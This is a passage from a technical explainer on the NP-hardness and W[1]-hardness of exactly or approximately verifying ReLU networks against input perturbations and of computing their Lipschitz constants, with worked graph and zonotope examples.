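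Steinberg's theorem implies the same hardness for every p above 1. So l_1 is the only l_p norm for which verification is easy for all convex networks, unless P = NP.

These results concern perturbations that increase the output. Decreasing it is easier. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* notes that minimizing the output of a convex network takes polynomial time.

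But a classifier's logit difference is rarely convex. Even if a convex network computes each logit, subtracting the correct class's logit gives that class's neurons negative weights. The triangle classifier avoided this because its correct class had a constant logit.

### Positive Cut

Froese and colleagues use a variant of Max-Cut called Positive Cut to study networks with both positive and negative output weights. In Positive Cut, each edge of a graph has an integer weight, which may be negative, and the task is to decide whether some cut has a positive total weight.

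They prove that Positive Cut is NP-complete by a reduction from Densest Cut, which Bonsma and colleagues had shown to be NP-hard. The density of a cut is the number of edges it cuts, divided by the number of pairs of nodes that it separates. Densest Cut asks whether some cut has density above a given fraction a/b. To turn this into Positive Cut, give every edge the weight b − a, and join every other pair of nodes by a new edge of weight −a. A cut that separates s pairs, of which e are original edges, then has total weight

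(b − a)e − a(s − e) = be − as

which is positive exactly when e/s is greater than a/b.

For example, suppose the graph is the path 1–2–3 and the fraction is 3/4. The two edges each get weight 1, and the pair 1–3 gets weight −3. Putting node 2 on one side by itself cuts both edges, so the cut has density 1 and weight 2. Putting node 1 on one side by itself separates it from two nodes but cuts only one edge, so the cut has density 1/2 and weight 1 − 3 = −2.

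The next step turns a weighted graph into a network,

f(x) = Σ w_ij |x_i − x_j|

where the sum runs over the edges. As in the norm network, two ReLU neurons compute each absolute value, but their output weight is now w_ij. If x_i is 1 for the nodes in one group and 0 for the rest, f(x) is the weight of the cut between them. A positive cut therefore gives a positive output.

Conversely, suppose f(x) is positive for some x. A threshold on the number line splits the nodes into those with larger and those with smaller coordinates, which is a cut. The distance |x_i − x_j| is the length of the interval where the threshold separates i from j. So f(x) is the sum, over the gaps between successive coordinates, of the gap's length times the weight of its cut. Since f(x) is positive, at least one of these cuts has positive weight.

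In a triangle with weights w_12 = 2, w_13 = −1 and w_23 = −3, every cut separates one node from the other two, so there are only three cuts to check. The last column shows the effect of changing w_13 to −3.

| Node alone | Weight of the cut | Weight with w_13 = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| 3 | −1 − 3 = −4 | −3 − 3 = −6 |

With the original weights, the point (0.6, 0.1, 0) gives f = 1 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.1. The gap from 0.1 to 0.6 contributes 0.5 × 1, and the gap from 0 to 0.1 contributes 0.1 × (−4). The cut for the first gap has a positive value and separates node 1 from the other nodes.

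With w_13 = −3, no input gives a positive output. By the triangle inequality, |x_1 − x_2| is at most |x_1 − x_3| + |x_2 − x_3|, so the positive term is at most two thirds of what the other two terms subtract.

### Hardness on every ball

Positive Cut concerns all inputs, whereas a verifier checks only those near x0. Froese and colleagues connect the two problems by scaling and shifting. The network has no biases, so multiplying x by a positive number multiplies f(x) by the same number. Therefore, if f is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points as close to 0 as we like.

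Let S be any set of inputs that contains a ball around some point z, and let t be any threshold. Changing the biases gives the network f(x − z) + t, whose output exceeds t somewhere on S exactly when f is positive somewhere. Deciding whether the output stays at or below t on all of S is therefore coNP-hard.

The theorem covers l_p balls of positive radius, half-spaces and the whole input space, because each contains an open set. Froese and colleagues conclude that the hardness comes from the ReLU layer itself, not from the set of allowed inputs.

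In the three-node example with the original weights, the perturbation (ε, 0, 0) raises the output by ε. It has length ε in every l_p norm, so a single attack works for all of them. The size of the worst case still depends on the norm, as this comparison with the unweighted triangle shows:

| Weights w_12, w_13, w_23 | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2ε | 2.83ε | 4ε |
| 2, −1, −3 | ε | 1.22ε | 2ε |
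| 2, −3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output of a convex network without biases can rise above 0 unless every neuron is trivial, so this is easy to check. The hard part is finding how far it can rise within the ball, which depends on the ball's shape. When the output weights have both signs, even deciding whether the output can rise above 0 is hard, and the ball's shape does not affect the answer.

If z = x0, the network's output at x0 is t and the two classes tie, which would be unusual for a classifier. Placing z slightly to one side gives the correct class a lead. With the weights 2, −1 and −3, let x0 = 0, t = 0 and z = (0, 0, −0.05). The output at x0 is f(0, 0, 0.05) = −0.2, so the correct class leads by 0.2. The perturbation (0.05, 0, −0.05) still changes the class because it gives f(0.05, 0, 0) = 0.05. Its l_1 length is 0.1, and it is shorter in every other l_p norm.

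The same shift works for any graph if we know a point where f is negative. Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding a point where f is nonzero, unless f is zero everywhere. If f is positive at that point, this already answers the question.

### Why checking the l_1 corners is not enough

Networks with output weights of both signs need not be convex, so their maximum over the l_1 ball need not lie at a corner.

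The corners of the l_1 ball correspond to cuts that separate one node from the rest. On three nodes these are all the cuts, so the corner check gives the right answer. With four nodes it can fail, for example when w_12 = w_34 = −3 and the other four edges have weight 1. Each node then has edges with weights −3, 1 and 1, so separating it from the rest gives a cut of weight −1, and all eight corners of the l_1 ball give an output of −ε.

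But the cut between {1, 2} and {3, 4} has weight 4. Adding ε/2 to both x_1 and x_2 gives a perturbation of l_1 norm ε and an output of 2ε. This point lies halfway between the corners (ε, 0, 0, 0) and (0, ε, 0, 0), where the output is −ε. If the network were convex, the output at the midpoint could not exceed −ε.

In general, dividing a budget of ε equally among k nodes in one group raises the output by ε/k times the weight of the cut. If no weight is negative, moving several nodes together never raises the output more than moving the best single node, because the weight of the group's cut is at most the sum of the weights of the k cuts that each separate one node from the rest. This can fail when edges inside the group have negative weights. Moving nodes 1 and 2 together avoids cutting the edge of weight −3 between them, so a verifier may have to consider groups of every size.

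### Comparing two zonotopes

Whether f is ever positive is also a geometric question. We can scale each neuron so that its output weight is 1 or −1. The input weights of the neurons with output weight 1 then generate a zonotope Z⁺, and those of the neurons with output weight −1 generate a zonotope Z⁻.

To go as far as possible in a direction x, we include every generator g with g·x > 0 in full and leave out the rest. The resulting value is Σ max(0, g·x), which the corresponding ReLU neurons compute. So f(x) is how far Z⁺ extends in direction x minus how far Z⁻ does.

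If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, f is never positive. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a flat boundary separates that point from Z⁻ because Z⁻ is convex, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary makes f positive. Therefore, f stays at or below 0 exactly when Z⁻ contains Z⁺. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the two problems as equivalent.

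With the weights 2, −1 and −3, Z⁺ is the segment from (−2, 2, 0) to (2, −2, 0). Z⁻ is a parallelogram that consists of the points

s(1, 0, −1) + t(0, 1, −1), with |s| ≤ 1 and |t| ≤ 3

The endpoint (2, −2, 0) requires s = 2 and t = −2, so it lies outside. Changing w_13 to −3 relaxes the first condition to |s| ≤ 3, and the whole segment then fits inside.

Kulmburg and Althoff (2021), in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, proved that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-complete. A linear program can easily check whether the outer zonotope contains a single point by looking for suitable multipliers, but the inner zonotope can have exponentially many corners. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) points out that containment would be easy to check if we had the outer zonotope as a list of inequalities, since we could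 check them one at a time. But a zonotope with m generators in n dimensions can have up to 2 × C(m, n − 1) flat faces, where C(m, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the m generators. With 40 generators in 20 dimensions, that is up to about 260 billion inequalities.

The shape of the inner body affects the hardness of containment, just as the shape of the perturbation ball did for verifying convex networks. In *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024) study whether a given zonotope contains the image of an l_p ball under a matrix. For p = 1, checking the images of the ball's corners is enough. For every p above 1, they prove that the problem is coNP-hard by a reduction from the p→1 matrix norm.

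In a network, the inner body is always a zonotope, which is the image of a cube. The cube comes from the multipliers between 0 and 1, not from the perturbations, so it remains with l_1 perturbations.

A fast test can prove containment but not disprove it. Suppose both zonotopes are centred at 0, and let the columns of G and H be the generators of the inner and outer zonotopes, with multipliers between −1 and 1. The test uses linear programming to look for a matrix X such that HX = G and every row of X has l_1 norm at most 1. If such an X exists, each point Gα of the inner zonotope equals H(Xα). The entries of Xα lie between −1 and 1, so the point is also in the outer zonotope.

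If no such X exists, the inner zonotope may still fit. Kulmburg and colleagues proved that the test overestimates the scaling the outer zonotope would need by at most a factor of √m, where m is the number of inner generators. The test was always correct on the random pairs that Kulmburg and Althoff used to compare running times.

### Where the easy matrix norm stops helping

When the neurons come in pairs that compute absolute values, f(x) = ‖Ax‖_1 − ‖Bx‖_1 for two matrices A and B. If ‖Bx‖_1 is zero only at x = 0, f is positive somewhere exactly when

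the maximum of ‖Ax‖_1 over ‖Bx‖_1 ≤ 1

is greater than 1. Kulmburg calls such a maximum a generalized matrix norm. If B is the identity matrix, it is the easy 1→1 norm of A. For other matrices B, the set ‖Bx‖_1 ≤ 1 can have exponentially many corners, and computing the maximum is NP-hard. Kulmburg also notes that the usual duality between a matrix and its transpose fails for generalized norms.

The problem remains hard if A, rather than B, is a multiple of the identity. Kulmburg and Althoff show that zonotope containment is already coNP-hard when the inner zonotope is a cube. In that case, the network computes

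f(x) = r‖x‖_1 − ‖Bx‖_1

for some r > 0, and it has a positive output exactly when B stretches some vector by a factor of less than r. The largest factor by which B stretches a vector is its 1→1 norm, which is easy to compute, but the smallest factor is NP-hard to compute.

If B is square and invertible, the smallest factor is also easy to compute, because it is 1 divided by the 1→1 norm of the inverse. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, −2), the largest factor is 4 and the smallest is 1.6. The matrices in Kulmburg and Althoff's proof have more rows than columns, so they have no inverse. The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest l_1 norm of any point in a parallelotope, the image of a cube under an invertible matrix. This largest value is the ∞→1 norm of that matrix. A verification problem can therefore encode a hard matrix norm even when the perturbations have bounded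 l_1 length and the corresponding matrix norm is easy to compute.

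## Is an approximate answer or a Lipschitz constant easier to compute?

For ReLU networks in general, neither is easier. A polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the ∞→1 norm of any matrix to within a factor of 1.78. But unless P = NP, no such algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor for the largest output of a network with one hidden layer, or for the size of the smallest successful perturbation. Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the output can change, are NP-hard to compute for networks with one hidden layer and NP-hard to approximate within any factor for networks with two.

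### Estimating the largest output

An estimate within a factor of α lies between the true value divided by α and the true value times α. However large α is, the estimate is therefore 0 if and only if the true value is 0. So an algorithm with any such guarantee can distinguish a zero maximum from a positive one.

Approximating a network's maximum output within a multiplicative factor is already NP-hard for the networks that encode Positive Cut. Their maximum over a ball around 0 is positive if some cut has positive total weight and 0 otherwise. In the three-node example, the l_infinity maximum is 2ε with the weights 2, −1 and −3, and 0 with the weights 2, −3 and −3. Even an estimate within a factor of a million would distinguish a positive maximum from 0. Froese and colleagues therefore conclude that no factor is achievable for one hidden layer when linear inequalities describe the allowed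 inputs. Factors that grow with the size of the network are not achievable either.

The ∞→1 norm avoids this problem because it is zero only for the zero matrix. The hard networks subtract one sum of absolute values from another, and good estimates of two numbers can give a useless estimate of their difference. If the estimates are 100 and 99, each accurate to within 1%, the difference could be anything from about −1 to 3.

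Convex networks do no subtracting, and with one hidden layer and no biases they keep the norm's guarantee. Let W be the matrix of input weights, with the nonnegative output weights multiplied in, and let s be the sum of its rows. Since 2 max(0, z) = z + |z|,

2f(x) = s·x + ‖Wx‖_1

Replacing x with −x changes only the sign of s·x, so using |s·x| in place of s·x doesn't change the maximum over the cube. The maximum of 2f is therefore the ∞→1 norm of W with s added as an extra row, and the semidefinite relaxation estimates the network's maximum to within the same constant factor, K_G.

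### Additive error

An algorithm with an additive guarantee may be off by a fixed amount, so it need not distinguish a zero maximum from a tiny positive one. That amount must be set relative to the network's scale, because multiplying the output weights by a million multiplies the maximum by a million. The Positive Cut networks have integer weights, so a positive cut has weight at least 1 and its corner of the l_infinity ball gives an output of at least 2ε. Guaranteeing an error below ε is therefore NP-hard, even though the weights may be large.

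Guaranteeing a small error is still NP-hard when the error is measured as a share of the network's scale. The norm network of a graph with m edges has outputs of at most 2εm. Every graph has a cut with at least half its edges, so the true maximum output is at least εm, and an error of 1% of 2εm is at most 2% of the true maximum. Since it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 16/17 of the maximum cut, it is also NP-hard to guarantee an error this small.

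With two hidden layers, even a large error is out of reach. Take a Positive Cut network f and clip its output:

h(x) = max(0, f(x)/(2ε)) − max(0, f(x)/(2ε) − 1)

The output of h always lies between 0 and 1. Its maximum over the l_infinity ball is 1 if a positive cut exists and 0 otherwise, so an algorithm that approximates this maximum with a guaranteed error below 1/2 would determine whether a positive cut exists. By contrast, an algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 by always answering 1/2.

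For one hidden layer, these arguments do not settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of, say, 10% of the range of possible outputs. Another construction by Froese and colleagues shows how narrow the gap between yes and no cases can be in such proofs. It starts from a graph whose nodes fall into k groups. The problem is to choose one node from each group so that all k chosen nodes are joined to each other. The network has one input per group, which selects a node. Its output is a sum of spikes of height 1, one for each group and one for each pair of groups.

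If the required nodes exist, all the spikes can reach their full height together and the maximum is T = k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise, the maximum is at most T − 1. Guaranteeing an additive error below 1/2 is therefore NP-hard. For k = 10, however, the maximum is either 55 or at most 54, and a gap of 1 is less than 2% of the range.

### The smallest successful perturbation

One can also look for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, instead of fixing a radius. For the norm network, the length of this perturbation is the correct class's margin divided by the norm, so an estimate of the norm that is accurate to within some factor gives an estimate of the length that is accurate to within the same factor.

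Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that this does not extend to all ReLU networks. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the smallest l_1 perturbation within a factor of 0.99 ln n. Their proof starts from Set Cover, the problem of finding the fewest of d given sets that together contain all n elements. A greedy method that repeatedly picks the set with the most uncovered elements comes within a factor of about ln n of the minimum, and doing noticeably better is NP-hard.

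The network has one input u_j per set. All the inputs start at 0, and raising u_j to about 1 means choosing set j. With δ = 1/d, the network works in three steps:

1. For each set, it computes t_j = max(0, u_j − 1 + δ) − max(0, δ − u_j), which is positive only if u_j exceeds 1 − δ.
2. For each element, it takes the largest t_j among the sets that contain the element.
3. It outputs the smallest of these values.

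The output starts at −δ and becomes positive only when the chosen sets cover every element. Each chosen set adds slightly more than 1 − 1/d to the l_1 length of the perturbation. The shortest successful perturbation therefore has length (1 − 1/d) times the size of the smallest cover, up to an arbitrarily small amount.

The triangle graph gives a small instance. Its edges are the elements and its nodes are the sets, and each node covers the two edges that meet at it. A single node does not cover the third edge, so a cover needs two nodes. The perturbation (0.7, 0.7, 0), which has l_1 length 1.4, succeeds, and no perturbation of l_1 length 4/3 or less does.

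ReLU neurons can compute the larger of two numbers as max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), which requires both positive and negative weights. Finding the largest of more numbers this way takes more layers, so the depth of these networks is not bounded. The proof also depends on the l_1 norm, which increases with each set chosen. The l_infinity norm is no larger when every set is chosen than when only one is. Weng and colleagues state the theorem with n as the number of neurons, but in the proof n is the number of elements. The networks have more neurons than elements, so the constant in front of the logarithm is smaller when n is the number of neurons.

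Positive Cut gives a much stronger limit, which holds for networks with one hidden layer and in every l_p norm. In the shifted network f(x − z), the correct class has the highest score at x0. If a positive cut exists, some perturbation barely longer than the distance from x0 to z changes the predicted class; otherwise, no perturbation of any length does.

The argument still works if an algorithm only has to handle networks for which some perturbation succeeds. We can add a new input u that starts at 0 and a neuron max(0, u − R) with output weight 1. A large enough u then always changes the class, but if there is no positive cut, the perturbation must be longer than R.

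In the three-node example with z = (0, 0, −0.05) and R = 50, the smallest successful perturbation has length at most about 0.05 for the weights 2, −1 and −3, and at least 50 for the weights 2, −3 and −3. We can write R in binary and make it exponentially larger than the distance to z, so it is NP-hard to guarantee even an exponentially large approximation factor. The Set Cover networks are still informative because they don't need such large numbers and their inputs can stay between 0 and 1.

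### What a Lipschitz constant measures

The global Lipschitz constant of a network f is the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖_p over all pairs of different inputs. The local constant is the largest value over pairs from a given region, such as a ball around x0.

A global or local Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius, within which no perturbation can change the class. If the logit difference is m below the threshold at x0 and has global constant L, every perturbation shorter than m/L is safe. With a local constant L_R for the ball of radius R around x0, every perturbation shorter than both R and m/L_R is safe.

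A certified radius can be far too small even if we know the Lipschitz constant exactly. Consider the toy network f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x) at x0 = 1, where the output is 1, with a threshold of 1.5. The steepest slope anywhere is 1, so the global constant certifies a radius of 0.5. The output is constant between 0 and 2, so the local constant there is 0 and certifies a radius of 1. But the output never exceeds 1 for any input, so no perturbation can reach the threshold.

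For a ReLU network, finding the constant means finding the steepest linear region. Within a region where f(x) = a·x + b, the output changes by at most ‖a‖_{p*} per unit of distance, by the definition of the dual norm. A straight line between two inputs crosses finitely many regions, so the average rate of change along it cannot exceed the largest of these values. Some direction within the steepest region attains that value, so

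L_p(f) = the largest ‖a‖_{p*} over all linear regions

Only regions that contain an open set count toward the Lipschitz constant. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) illustrates why with the function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals x everywhere. PyTorch sets the slope of a ReLU neuron to 0 at its switching point, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0 instead of 1. A search over these computed slopes could overestimate the Lipschitz constant.

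Jordan and Dimakis also extend the formula to networks with several outputs by replacing the dual norm with an induced norm of the matrix of slopes. If we measure inputs in l_infinity and outputs in l_1, the Lipschitz constant of the linear map x → Ax is the ∞→1 norm of A. Computing a Lipschitz constant can therefore be NP-hard for networks with many outputs, even without ReLU neurons.

### Convex networks and zonotopes

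With a single output, the norm problem returns as soon as there is one hidden layer. Let f be a convex network,

f(x) = Σ max(0, w_i·x + b_i)

where we have again multiplied the output weights into the w_i and b_i. In each linear region, the slope a is the sum of the w_i whose neurons are on. It is therefore a point of the zonotope Z generated by the w_i, with every multiplier equal to 0 or 1. This shows that L_p(f) is at most the largest l_p* norm of any point in Z.

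To show that the two are equal, note that a norm is convex, so its maximum over Z occurs at a corner. Each corner is the farthest point of Z in some direction x, and we reach it by including exactly the generators with w_i·x > 0. Far out in that direction the biases no longer matter, and the same neurons are on. The slope there is the corner itself. Hence, as *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* also derives,

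L_p(f) = the largest ‖z‖_{p*} over all z in Z

For the norm network f(x) = ‖Ax‖_1, the generators are the rows of A and their negatives, so Z consists of the points Aᵀt with every |t_i| ≤ 1. For l_infinity inputs, the dual norm is l_1, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest ‖Aᵀt‖_1. This is the ∞→1 norm of Aᵀ, which equals that of A. For l_p inputs, the Lipschitz constant is likewise the p→1 norm of A, by duality.

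In the triangle network, Z is a hexagon whose corners are the six orderings of (2, 0, −2). The Lipschitz constant is therefore 4 for l_infinity inputs, 2√2 for l_2 and 2 for l_1. For the classifier with margin 0.35, the l_infinity constant certifies a radius of 0.0875, the largest possible.

A slightly different network has a Lipschitz constant determined by the graph's maximum cut. It has one input per edge and one neuron per node, with the columns of the graph's matrix B as input weights and no biases. The corners of Z are then vectors Bs with every s_i equal to 0 or 1. In each of these vectors, the entry for an edge is 1 or −1 if the edge is cut and 0 otherwise. If the maximum cut is c, the Lipschitz constant is c^(1/p*) for l_p inputs, which is c for l_infinity and √c for l_2. Computing the Lipschitz constant is therefore NP-hard for every rational p > 1, even for convex networks with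 one hidden layer.

*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) uses almost this network, with n nearly identical outputs, to study controllers that solve an optimization problem at every step. It proves that approximating the l_2 sensitivity of such a controller to within about 3% is NP-hard. The 2→1 norm result for networks is stronger, because it makes approximation within any factor below about 1.25 NP-hard.

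For l_1 inputs, the constant is easy to compute because the dual norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. For each coordinate, we add up the positive and negative entries of the w_i separately and keep the total with the larger absolute value. Froese and colleagues extend this to convex networks of any depth, using two linear programs per input.

The approximation guarantee for l_infinity inputs also holds for the Lipschitz constant of convex networks with one hidden layer. Biases do not affect Z, so we can drop them. Then f(x) is the maximum of z·x over z in Z, and the maximum of f over a ball of radius ε around 0 is ε times the Lipschitz constant. The extra-row construction above therefore estimates this constant to within a factor of K_G.

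### Hardness for general networks

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the l_2 Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard. Their result did not settle whether approximating it might be easier.

Jordan and Dimakis showed two years later that it is not easier for l_1 and l_infinity inputs and networks with two hidden layers. They start from the problem of finding a graph's largest independent set, a group of nodes with no edges between them. The network has one input per node, and the first hidden layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1. The second layer has one neuron per node, which switches on only if the node's value is close to 1 and its neighbours' values are all close to −1, so the neurons of two neighbouring nodes can't both be on.

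The output is the sum of these neurons, each divided by one plus its node's number of neighbours. Each active neuron then contributes exactly 1 to the l_1 norm of the slope, and the contributions never cancel. The Lipschitz constant for l_infinity inputs is therefore the size of the largest independent set. It is 1 for the triangle and 2 for the path 1–2–3, where nodes 1 and 3 are not joined. For l_1 inputs, adding an input whose slope grows with the number of active neurons gives the same kind of result.

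This rules out approximation factors that grow almost as fast as the size of the network. Jordan and Dimakis assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the weaker assumption P ≠ NP is enough, because Zuckerman proved in 2006 that it implies the limit on approximating the largest independent set.

A reduction from Positive Cut shows that, at the same depth, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard for every l_p norm. Froese and colleagues pass the output of a one-hidden-layer network f through one more ReLU neuron, which gives max(0, f(x)). If f is never positive, this function is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. When inputs are measured in the l_infinity norm, the three-node example has a constant of 10 with the weights 2, −1 and −3, and 0 with the weights 2, −3 and −3.

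This argument needs the second hidden layer. With only one hidden layer, a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a network is zero everywhere, so distinguishing a zero Lipschitz constant from a positive one also takes polynomial time.

For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues instead prove that exact computation is NP-hard in every l_p norm, including l_1. They reuse the network of spikes and add an input y, each unit of which shifts all the other inputs by T. If the required k nodes exist, all T spikes can rise at once and the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². Otherwise, at least one spike is flat at every point, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. The spikes need output weights of both signs, which is unavoidable for l_1 because the l_1 constant is easy to compute when the network is convex.

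For k = 10, the two values are 24,200 and 24,192, so an estimate with 1% error could not distinguish them. For l_infinity inputs, the norm networks give a stronger hardness result, since approximation within any factor below π/2 (about 1.57) is NP-hard. For l_1 inputs and one hidden layer, neither argument rules out a good approximation.

| Result | Input norm | Hidden layers | Weights after the first layer | What is NP-hard |
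|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut networks | l_p with p > 1 | 1 | nonnegative | exact value |
| Virmaux and Scaman | l_2 | 1 | unrestricted | exact value |
| Jordan and Dimakis | l_1 and l_infinity | 2 | both signs | factors almost as large as the network |
| Froese and colleagues | every l_p | 1 | both signs | exact value |
| Froese and colleagues | every l_p | 2 | both signs | every factor |

Local Lipschitz constants are in general no easier to compute than global ones. If a network has no biases, every linear region contains points arbitrarily close to 0, so the local constant on any ball around 0 equals the global one.

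An exact algorithm can still be useful on small networks. Jordan and Dimakis compute local constants for l_1 and l_infinity inputs with a mixed-integer program, which uses 0–1 variables to record which neurons are on. The program can take exponential time to solve, but stopping early still gives a valid upper bound on the constant.

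## Does a small input dimension or a shallow network make exact verification tractable?

A small input dimension helps only if the network is also shallow. When both the input dimension and the depth are fixed, exact verification takes polynomial time, because an algorithm can check the network's linear regions one by one. But the exponent grows with the input dimension, and under a standard assumption no algorithm can avoid this, even for one hidden layer. With unlimited depth, exact verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

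### Enumerating the linear regions

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between off and on along a flat boundary, which is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. These boundaries divide the input space into regions, and within each region the network is linear, up to a constant. For l_1 and l_infinity perturbations, one linear program per region finds the largest output in the part of the perturbation ball inside that region. The largest of these values is the worst case. The triangle network has six regions, one for each ordering of its inputs, and all six linear programs give 4ε.

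Deeper networks need one round of cutting per layer. Inside each region of the first layer, that layer's outputs are linear functions of the input, so each second-layer neuron also has a flat boundary there. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that cuts every region along these new boundaries, uses linear programs to discard pieces with no interior, and moves on to the next layer.

With n neurons in a layer, n boundaries in d dimensions create at most

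C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, which is roughly n^d or fewer. Each layer can multiply the number of regions by this much, so h hidden layers give up to about n^(hd). Many papers count the output as a layer too, so they write n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with ℓ layers. The table uses n = 100 and assumes a computer that solves 1,000 linear programs per second.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | n^(hd) | Sharper bound from the sum | Time for the sharper bound |
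|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10^4 | 5,051 | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 1 | 10^10 | 7.9 × 10^7 | 22 hours |
| 10 | 1 | 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 600 years |
| 5 | 2 | 10^20 | 6.3 × 10^15 | 200,000 years |
| 784 | 1 | 10^1568 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^19 years |

The last row is for a 28 × 28 greyscale image, which gives the network 784 inputs. That is more than its 100 neurons, so all 2^100 on/off patterns can occur.

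A small input dimension does not make exact verification tractable if the network is deep. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues tested have only five inputs, but they have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so the upper bound on the number of regions, n^(hd), is about 10^51. A particular network may have far fewer regions than the bound allows. Froese and colleagues doubt that this makes verification tractable in general, because it is unclear which natural assumptions would keep the number small, or whether trained networks satisfy them.

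### What W[1]-hardness rules out

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a polynomial whose exponent does not depend on d. The function f may grow very fast, but this is still much better than n^d. With n = 100 and d = 20, for example, 2^d × n is about 10^8 and n^d is 10^40. Deciding whether a single ReLU layer always gives different outputs for different inputs is fixed-parameter tractable in d, since it takes time (d + 1)^d times a polynomial, although it is coNP-complete when d is unrestricted.

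At the learning theory conference COLT in 2025, Froese and three co-authors posed the same question as an open problem for verification and for Lipschitz constants. An ICLR 2026 paper showed, by a reduction from the clique problem, that the answer for verification is no. Froese and colleagues extended that paper in September 2026.

A clique is a group of nodes that are all joined to each other. Trying every group of k nodes in a graph with n nodes takes about n^k steps, and nobody knows a fixed-parameter algorithm for finding a clique of size k, meaning one that takes only f(k) times a polynomial in n. W[1] is the class of parameterized problems that reduce to this one. If a problem is W[1]-hard, a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[1]. Researchers believe that this is impossible, an assumption written FPT ≠ W[1], which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

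The reductions from earlier sections do not prove W[1]-hardness. The network for Max-Cut has one input for each node of the graph, so an algorithm that takes time 2^d on this network, where d is the input dimension, is no faster than trying every cut. To prove W[1]-hardness, a reduction from the clique problem must make d depend only on the clique size k, so that a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would also find cliques in time f(k) times a polynomial.

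Froese and colleagues achieve this with the network of spikes described earlier, which encodes the search for a clique with one node from each of k groups and has only one input per group. Every node gets a whole number ω, and an input selects the node by taking the value ω. Three ReLU neurons make a spike of height 1 at ω,

max(0, 8(x − ω) + 1) − max(0, 16(x − ω)) + max(0, 8(x − ω) − 1)

which is zero unless x is within 1/8 of ω. For each edge, three more neurons make a spike in the sum of two inputs, at the sum of the two nodes' numbers.

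The numbers must be chosen so that each sum identifies a single pair. If one group had the numbers 1 and 2 and another had 3 and 4, a sum of 5 could come from either 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. The proof therefore uses a Sidon set, a set of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Such a set with m elements needs no number larger than about m³, so the weights stay small.

For the triangle, with each node in its own group, the node numbers can be 1, 2 and 4. The edges then have the numbers 3, 5 and 6. At the input (1, 2, 4), all three node spikes and all three edge spikes reach height 1, so the network outputs 6. If we delete any edge, the output can't exceed 5.

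Subtracting 5 from the output turns this into a question about whether the output is ever positive. In general, the constant is one less than the number of spikes a clique would make. One extra input then replaces the biases, which makes d = k + 1. As with the Positive Cut networks, the hardness applies to every l_p ball. It also applies to zonotope containment, which is the same question in geometric form. Each neuron has at most three inputs, so the problem stays hard even when the weights are sparse.

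Estimating the maximum output within any factor is W[1]-hard too, by the same argument as for Positive Cut.

### Why each extra layer makes the problem harder

W[1] is the first in a series of classes that continues with W[2], W[3] and so on. Each class contains the one before it, and researchers believe that each is strictly larger. A typical problem in W[t] is to decide whether a logical formula with t alternating levels of "and" and "or" can be satisfied by making exactly k variables true. Froese and colleagues prove that verifying a network with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard in the input dimension.

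With two hidden layers, each of the k inputs holds the index of one variable to make true. The first hidden layer uses spikes to convert these indices into a value for each variable. The second layer computes each "or" by adding the values of its variables and clipping the sum at 1. The output is the sum of the m "or" values minus (m − 1), which is positive only if every "or" is positive.

Suppose we want k nodes of the triangle that together touch every edge. The formula is (1 or 2) and (1 or 3) and (2 or 3). For k = 2, the input (1, 3) makes all three parts true, so the output is 3 − 2 = 1. For k = 1, at most two parts can be true, so no input gives a positive output. More hidden layers evaluate more levels of the formula.

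Adding a second hidden layer also affects simpler questions, such as whether a network is convex. A polynomial-time algorithm can check this for a network with one hidden layer by looking at each boundary separately, but the problem is W[1]-hard with two.

If the depth is unlimited, one input can encode all k choices as its digits. Suppose there are ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and the input is 472. The first hidden layer compares it with 100, 200, …, 900. Four of these thresholds are below 472, so the first digit is 4. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, and the next layer extracts the 7 in the same way. The rest of the network evaluates the formula. Inputs that are not whole numbers can produce fractional "digits", but whatever real numbers the evaluation part receives, its output is positive only if the formula has a solution.

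Verification is therefore NP-hard at d = 1. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can exactly verify networks of arbitrary depth in polynomial time, even if they have only one input.

### Is enumeration the best possible method?

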